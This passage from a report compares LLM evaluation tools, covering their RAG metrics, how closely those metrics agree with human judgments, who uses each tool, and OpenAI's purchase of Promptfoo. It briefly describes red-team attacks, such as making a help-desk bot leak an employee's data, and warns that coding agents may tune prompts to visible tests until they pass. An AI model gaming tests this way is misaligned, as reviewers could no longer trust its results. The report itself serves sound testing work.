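`contextTransform` is a JavaScript expression that extracts the retrieved passages from the bot's response. A developer can also write the context into the test file, which tests the model alone because the search can't cause a bad answer. To test the search alone, Promptfoo's guide uses a retrieval script as the target and checks that the names of the expected documents appear in its output. This check needs no grader model. If the developer lists scripts for three databases, the grid shows their results side by side.

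The default thresholds suit this example badly. Promptfoo lists a default of 0.5 for all four metrics, so the bot's answer, half of it invented, passes with a faithfulness of exactly 0.5, while the search, which found everything the reference answer needs, fails with a context relevance of 0.25. (Promptfoo's *Context faithfulness* gives that metric's default as 0, which would also pass the answer.) For a help desk, a faithfulness threshold of 0.9 or higher makes more sense, and context relevance is better monitored than used as a condition for release. According to Promptfoo's *Context relevance*, a low score can mean either a bad search or a good one that also returned supporting material.

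Context relevance also depends on how the developer formats the passages. Promptfoo counts passages if they are in an array, lines if the text has several lines, and sentences if the text is a single paragraph. Suppose each of the four passages had three sentences and only one sentence was needed. The same search would score 1/4 if the developer supplied the passages as an array and 1/12 if the developer joined them into one paragraph.

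One of the guide's examples can also distort scores, because it drops every source with a relevance of 0.7 or less before grading. If the model was given those sources, the context relevance score will be too high, and the faithfulness check may mark a claim as unsupported even though a discarded source contains it. The grader should therefore receive exactly the same text as the model.

The guide also says that `context-recall` accuracy falls from 80% to 10–30% when the documents and the expected answer are in different languages. It attributes the drop to text matching, which is odd because the check uses a grader model. The figures look like rough estimates, so a company with Spanish policies and English tests should check a few cases by hand.

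What Promptfoo lacks is a built-in metric that depends on the order of the passages. There is none among its model-graded metrics, and none among its deterministic ones. Writing one takes a few lines of Python, provided somebody has listed the useful documents for each question:

```python
def get_assert(output, context):
    useful = context["vars"]["useful"].split()
    found, total = 0, 0.0
    for rank, name in enumerate(output.splitlines(), start=1):
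        if name in useful:
            found += 1
            total += found / rank
    return total / found if found else 0.0
```

This assumes that the retrieval script prints one document name per line. The score is 0.5 for the four passages in their original order and 1.0 after the reordering. The difference matters most to a team that is tuning its search, because if the useful passages reliably come first, the bot can send the model two passages instead of four. The order matters less to a team that always sends all four.

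### Similar names, different calculations

| Tool | Scores for the answer | Scores for the search | Rank-sensitive metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Faithfulness, answer relevance | Context recall, context relevance | No |
| Ragas | Faithfulness, answer relevance | Context recall, context precision | Yes |
| DeepEval | Faithfulness, answer relevancy | Contextual recall, precision and relevancy | Yes |
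| LangSmith | Groundedness, helpfulness | Retrieval relevance | No |
| Inspect | None built in | None built in | No |
| OpenAI Evals library | None built in | None built in | No |

The biggest difference that this table doesn't show is in faithfulness. Ragas and Promptfoo count a claim only if the context supports it, while DeepEval's metric by default counts any claim the context doesn't contradict. No passage supports or contradicts the claim about resending the link by text, so the bot's answer would score 1/2 in Promptfoo and 2/2 in DeepEval. The stricter definition is right for a bot that must not invent policies.

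DeepEval's contextual relevancy is also more generous, because it counts everything relevant to the question, not just the minimum needed to answer it. A grader could reasonably count the single-use passage and give 2/4 where Promptfoo gives 1/4. DeepEval's contextual precision uses the rank-based formula. DeepEvalEx's *Contextual Precision Metric*, a guide to an Elixir package modelled on DeepEval, illustrates the effect of order with three passages, two of them useful. The score is 0.83 if the useless passage is in the middle and 0.58 if it comes first.

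Even within Ragas, "context precision" can mean several things. Ragas' *Context Precision* includes a version that compares document IDs and divides the number of useful documents retrieved by the total number retrieved. In the example it gives 2/4, which happens to match the rank-based score, but it stays at 0.5 when the useful passages move to the top. Another version, for teams without reference answers, has the grader compare each passage with the bot's response. The bot's mistakes can then affect the retrieval score. If the bot ignored four perfect passages and made up an answer, none of the passages would seem useful.

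LangSmith's graders are coarser because the ready-made OpenEvals prompts for groundedness, helpfulness and retrieval relevance all produce true-or-false results by default. One unsupported claim should make the whole answer ungrounded. That suits a release gate, but it won't show whether a new prompt has cut the invented claims from five to one.

The names vary even more outside the six tools. Galileo's *Context Relevance* measures whether the retrieved passages together cover everything needed to answer the question, which is closer to what Ragas and Promptfoo call recall. The four passages would score high on it and low on Promptfoo's metric of the same name.

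Inspect and the OpenAI Evals library leave RAG scoring to the user. In Inspect, the developer's solver must run the search and store the passages, and a custom `model_graded_qa` template can then show them to the grader. In the OpenAI library, the user can put the passages in the data file and refer to them in a `ModelBasedClassify` template. Both methods give a single verdict on whether the context supports the answer. Splitting the answer into claims or scoring the order of the passages takes extra code. Using the existing Ragas metrics is easier than rewriting them. Databricks offers them as scorers on its platform, and an Inspect scorer or a Promptfoo Python assertion could call the Ragas library in much the same way.

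### How well the scores match human judgment

Es and colleagues tested their metrics on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent for the model they used to have learned about. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page, and two people judged pairs of answers or contexts. To test faithfulness, for example, they compared an answer written with the page to one written without it. The authors then counted how often each metric preferred the same item as the people did, and ran two simpler methods that asked ChatGPT directly for a score or for a choice between the two:

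| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas metrics | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| ChatGPT scores from 0 to 10 | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| ChatGPT picks the better one | 54% | 40% | 52% |

The faithfulness result is a good argument for checking claims one at a time, but the context relevance result is much weaker. With 50 pairs, the 70% result has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, which includes the 63% that ChatGPT reached by simply giving a score. The paper reports that ChatGPT struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts. Because the pairs were built to differ, the test shows that the metrics can separate a good answer from a bad one. It doesn't show that a faithfulness score of 0.8 means the same thing in two different applications.

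Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) reported that ARES beat Ragas by 59.3 percentage points on context relevance and 14.4 on answer relevance. ARES trains small grader models on documents like the user's own and corrects their scores with human labels, 300 of them in this test. The researchers used six public datasets and mixed good and bad examples to imitate nine RAG systems with success rates from 70% to 90%.

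The 59-point gap is probably misleading. Ragas was right about context relevance only 15% to 36% of the time, whereas a grader that called every passage relevant would have been right about 80% of the time. The likely reason is that the two tools define relevance differently. ARES labels a whole passage relevant or irrelevant, while the 2023 Ragas metric gave the share of sentences needed to answer the question, so a relevant passage with one crucial sentence in ten would get 0.1. The tools were almost equally good at ranking the nine systems, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. ARES led by 0.065 on context relevance and 0.132 on answer relevance. With 36 pairs, that is about one more pair in the right order on context relevance and two or three more on answer relevance. Both tools have changed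 too much since then for these numbers to guide a choice today.

Rehman and colleagues made the most recent comparison with human judgments, but they tested their own R version of the metrics, not the Ragas library. They asked 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and retrieved five passages for each question. Two annotators judged the same passages and claims as the grader, GPT-4o mini, without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The grader agreed with them on 80.0% to 98.7% of items, depending on the metric and the document.

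On faithfulness, the grader and the annotators agreed 90% to 93% of the time, but the annotators considered nearly all the claims supported, which inflates the figure just as a calibration set with few failures does. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the grader and the annotators it was 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 for the three documents, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 between the two annotators. The grader and the annotators seldom flagged the same claims, although the metric is meant to flag invented claims. A stronger grader would probably do better.

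All 90 questions had answers in the documents, so the study didn't cover refusals, which these metrics handle badly. Rehman and colleagues explain that "I don't know" scores zero on answer relevance and contains no claims to check for faithfulness. A help desk bot should admit it doesn't know when the search finds nothing, so those cases need their own test, such as a rubric that requires the bot to decline.

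No published test seems to run the RAG metrics of all six tools on the same labelled answers. The closest is *Benchmarking LLM as a judge RAG triad metrics*, in which the vendor Snowflake tested other graders. Snowflake's context relevance grader found 87% of the relevant passages, but only 51% of the passages it marked as relevant were. Of the answers its answer relevance grader marked as relevant, 99% were, but it missed a third of the relevant answers. Both low and high scores from the first grader would be worth investigating, while a low score from the second might only mean that the grader was too strict.

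## Who uses each tool and who controls it

Many of the differences described so far exist because the tools' makers had different users in mind. The tools have mostly attracted those users, though some people use a tool designed for a different group.

### Who uses what

Promptfoo began as a public code repository in April 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and became a company in 2024. Its founders wanted to help developers test AI applications, and the grid of prompts and models suits developers who must choose one of each for a product. They soon found a second audience. Webster and D'Angelo recall in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially in large companies. Promptfoo responded with red teaming, in which the tool generates attacks on an application, such as attempts to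 make a help-desk bot leak an employee's data.

This brought in corporate security teams, who may never open a YAML file. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes a shared dashboard for paying customers, where security and compliance staff can follow findings across many applications. Webster and D'Angelo say that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Promptfoo. That is at least 126 companies, but the announcement doesn't say whether a company counts if only one developer there has tried the tool.

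Inspect best suits government institutes, safety evaluators and AI laboratories, who want to know what a model can do rather than whether a product follows its company's policies. The UK AI Security Institute, which released Inspect in May 2024, is one of these users. Inspect's tutorial includes a hacking exercise in which an agent explores an isolated Linux machine to find hidden text within 30 messages. Such tests require strong isolation, and Inspect supports several kinds, from Docker containers to full virtual machines. The 200-plus ready-made evals also help evaluators more than product teams, because a laboratory can run a published benchmark on each new model, but no public benchmark covers a company's own rules, such as the help desk's reset policy.

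AI labs also use tools made for testing applications. Promptfoo's GitHub page lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, and both companies sell applications as well as models. Conversely, a product team whose agent changes real accounts may be better off with Inspect.

DeepEval attracts Python teams because its tests run under pytest, which many of them already use. In *Top 5 LLM Evaluation Frameworks in 2026, Compared*, an article on DeepEval's own site, Ip advises teams that can't use Python or want everything in YAML to look elsewhere. Version 4.0 is also aimed at people who program through coding agents, which can generate a dataset, run the tests, edit the prompt and repeat until the tests pass. The agent may fit the prompt to those particular tests, so the team should keep some cases hidden from it.

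People who build RAG systems use Ragas because it grew out of research on scoring those systems. It also influences people who don't install it, since Databricks, Promptfoo, and Rehman and colleagues have reused its metrics or methods.

LangSmith is a natural choice for teams that already build with LangChain's libraries, because the same company makes both and records of real conversations can become test cases. Teams that don't use those libraries can also run evals on it.

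The OpenAI Evals library owes its following to its early history. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it offered people who contributed good evals faster access to the model. Star History, a site that tracks GitHub projects, counts 442 contributors to the library and 14 days on GitHub's trending list, 12 of them in 2023.

### What the numbers measure

The numbers of Promptfoo developers come from Webster and D'Angelo, and DeepEval's numbers come from Ip. Star History counted the OpenAI library's stars. The other star counts come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from GitHub.

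| Tool | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 350,000 developers in total, 130,000 active each month | March 2026 |
| Promptfoo | 26,998 GitHub stars | 9 November 2026 |
| Inspect | 3,209 GitHub stars | 9 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Evals library | 19,800 GitHub stars | 22 November 2026 |
| DeepEval | Nearly 17,000 GitHub stars, over 8 million downloads in a month | July 2026 |

Stars are a poor measure of use because people add them as bookmarks and seldom remove them when they stop using a tool or never start. The OpenAI library has about six times as many stars as Inspect, and it gained 39 more in the week to 22 November, although nobody pushed a change to its code that week. Inspect's developers published a release on 7 November and were still changing the code on the day of the count.

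Inspect's low star count mostly reflects the size of its audience. Few organisations test the most capable models, so Inspect would have few stars even if all of them used it. Stars also don't measure how much a tool is used. One of those organisations may run thousands of test cases on a model before its release, and thousands of people may star Promptfoo after reading about it without ever running a test. Catalogues aren't much better evidence of use. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for Inspect, though a government institute built it for its own work.

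Machines do most of the downloading, so download counts don't measure how many people use a tool. If a team makes 20 changes on each of 22 working days, and every change starts a CI job that installs DeepEval from scratch, that team produces 440 downloads a month. About 18,000 such teams would account for all 8 million. Ip's figure also covers only PyPI, the Python package index. Promptfoo's main installation command uses npm, the JavaScript equivalent, so PyPI downloads can't be used to compare the two tools' user numbers. LangSmith's downloads would be even harder to interpret, because installing LangChain's core Python package also installs the LangSmith client.

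Promptfoo's own figures come closest to measuring use, but the company published them the day it announced its sale and didn't explain how it counted. By its count, 350,000 developers had tried Promptfoo, and about 130,000 used it in a typical month. Its growth is more certain, since its repository had 5,756 stars in March 2025 and nearly five times as many 20 months later.

### How Promptfoo became part of OpenAI

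Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million before the sale, most of it in an $18.4 million round in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its main investors were Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, and the company had 23 people.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run agents. The plan focused mostly on testing with automated attacks, security checks during development, and compliance records, and less on general evals. OpenAI also pledged to keep developing the open-source project.

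The agreement still had to meet the usual closing conditions. A week later, Promptfoo added a README note, dated 16 March, saying that it "has joined OpenAI". The deal had probably closed by then, though neither company seems to have announced a closing date. In the current README, Promptfoo describes itself as "now part of OpenAI".

### The end of OpenAI's hosted Evals

OpenAI then retired its own competing product, the hosted dashboard and API. It had promoted a set of agent-building tools only eight months earlier, in OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), partly as a replacement for evals that developers assembled by hand. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

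- 3 June 2026: OpenAI notified developers that it was ending the product.
- 31 October: existing evals became read-only.
- 30 November: the dashboard and API were due to shut down.

Developers therefore had 180 days' notice, but could edit their evals for only the first 150. OpenAI names Promptfoo as the replacement. The shutdown also covers the graders used in evals, but graders used for fine-tuning (training a model further on a developer's own examples) have a separate timetable.

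There is no clear public confirmation that OpenAI shut the service down on the scheduled day. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, still described the shutdown as scheduled. Developers should assume that the service is gone or soon will be. Gonzales warns that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails, because the release may still go through. The evals that can block a release are therefore the ones to move first.

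Simple evals are easy to rebuild. OpenAI used the example of sorting IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. The hosted version compared each answer with the right label. In Promptfoo, the whole eval could be:

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Reply with one word: Hardware, Software or Other. {{ticket_text}}'
providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-astra
defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: equals
      value: '{{correct_label}}'
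tests:
  - vars:
      ticket_text: My monitor won't turn on!
      correct_label: Hardware
```

The other tickets go in the same list or in a spreadsheet. An eval with a grader model takes longer because the new grader needs calibrating. OpenAI also leaves developers to set up any tools, agents or custom model connections themselves. Promptfoo has no replacement for the hosted screens for reviewing datasets and improving prompts, so colleagues who worked only in the dashboard lose more than the programmers.

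The missing export button made this harder. In the forum thread that cboisen started, someone explained that the JSONL file available from OpenAI's interface held only the results of a finished run, not the settings needed to run the eval again. Those results are still useful for checking the rebuilt graders.

### Whether OpenAI's ownership matters

OpenAI now owns a tool that companies use to decide whether to buy OpenAI's models or a competitor's. The company TinyFish argues in its newsletter that developers adopted Promptfoo because it belonged to nobody. It points out that the team now shares a roadmap with OpenAI's business platform, that OpenAI has announced no separation between the open-source project and the commercial product, and that the default grader for attack tests already ran on GPT-5. Ip also expects the roadmap to become less neutral, though he writes for a competitor of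 Promptfoo and gives DeepEval the top rating on all eight of his criteria.

The default OpenAI grader is weak evidence that the deal has biased Promptfoo, because the default predates the deal and ordinary evals don't always use an OpenAI grader. Rigged scoring would also be hard to hide in the fixed checks, because anyone can read their code. A gradual tilt toward OpenAI is a more plausible risk. For example, Promptfoo might support OpenAI's new models on the day of release but a competitor's three weeks later, or offer its best new features only in Frontier.

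Promptfoo's MIT licence lets anyone keep using the published code, change it, or start an independent version (a fork). But it doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish the next version on the same terms, or at all. It also doesn't cover services that run on Promptfoo's servers. According to Agent Security Index, the free edition is limited to 10,000 probes (attack attempts) a month.

A fork would need maintainers, and TinyFish doubts that anyone could easily recreate a community of 248 contributors. The help desk could run its two checks on an old version for years, with small repairs when a model's API changes. A lack of maintainers would affect a security team much sooner, because it constantly needs new attacks to test with.

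Promptfoo works with models from Anthropic and other companies, and with models that run on the user's own computer through a program called Ollama. A team can test this support today, but that doesn't guarantee Promptfoo will treat competing models equally next year. Promptfoo runs evals on the user's machine, so OpenAI doesn't receive a company's tests of Claude just because it owns the tool. OpenAI does receive Claude's answers if the company uses an OpenAI model to grade them.

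The last safeguard is the founders' promise to keep Promptfoo open source and to support "a diverse range of providers and models". Breaking it would hurt OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep it, because many of its business customers use several companies' models. But the promise has no end date or minimum level of support, and no independent board enforces it.

OpenAI's record with its own eval tools suggests that neglect is a bigger danger than bias. It closed its hosted product, which forced users to start again, and now gives little attention to its library, though users can still run their own copies. For a team that only tests its own application, Promptfoo's new owner is a minor concern as long as the tests stay in ordinary files. A team comparing GPT with Claude before a large purchase has more reason to be careful. It could use a third company's grader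 and also score the same saved answers in a second framework.

### Who pays for the other tools

Inspect is the only one of the six that doesn't depend on a company with a model or an eval platform to sell. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, develops it jointly with Meridian Labs and keeps the code in a government GitHub account under the MIT licence. This avoids the commercial conflict, but a future government could cut the institute's budget. Meridian reduces that risk somewhat, because people outside government would already know the code if the institute withdrew. Meridian also publishes its own add-ons, including the connection to Claude Code and a plugin that helps coding agents read Inspect's logs.

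Confident AI maintains DeepEval and earns money from a separate platform for shared reports and monitoring. The library runs without the platform and uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users much the same freedom as the MIT licence. The company has an incentive to keep the free library good enough to attract developers and to reserve the features managers want for the paid product. Promptfoo followed the same model before OpenAI bought it, so DeepEval may not stay independent either. Ip gives another example, the open-source library TruLens, which is outside the six. Snowflake took it over when it bought TruEra, and although the library is still open, its development increasingly centres on Snowflake's own platform.

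Ragas started at Exploding Gradients, a small company where Es and James worked when they wrote the 2023 Ragas paper. It is also under Apache 2.0, and it has expanded from RAG into generating test questions and scoring agents. Before relying on it, a team should check the latest release and recent replies to bug reports to see how quickly the maintainers fix bugs. If maintenance stopped, the formulas for the metrics would still be easy to copy, but the code that connects the metrics to current models would soon be out of date.

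LangChain, a venture-backed company, funds LangSmith and sells it as a service. Because the platform is proprietary, its customers are in much the same position as users of OpenAI's hosted Evals were. If the service closes, they can keep the client libraries but will lose the dashboards and anything stored only on the platform. Teams can limit that loss by regularly exporting their datasets and keeping their evaluator functions with the rest of their code.
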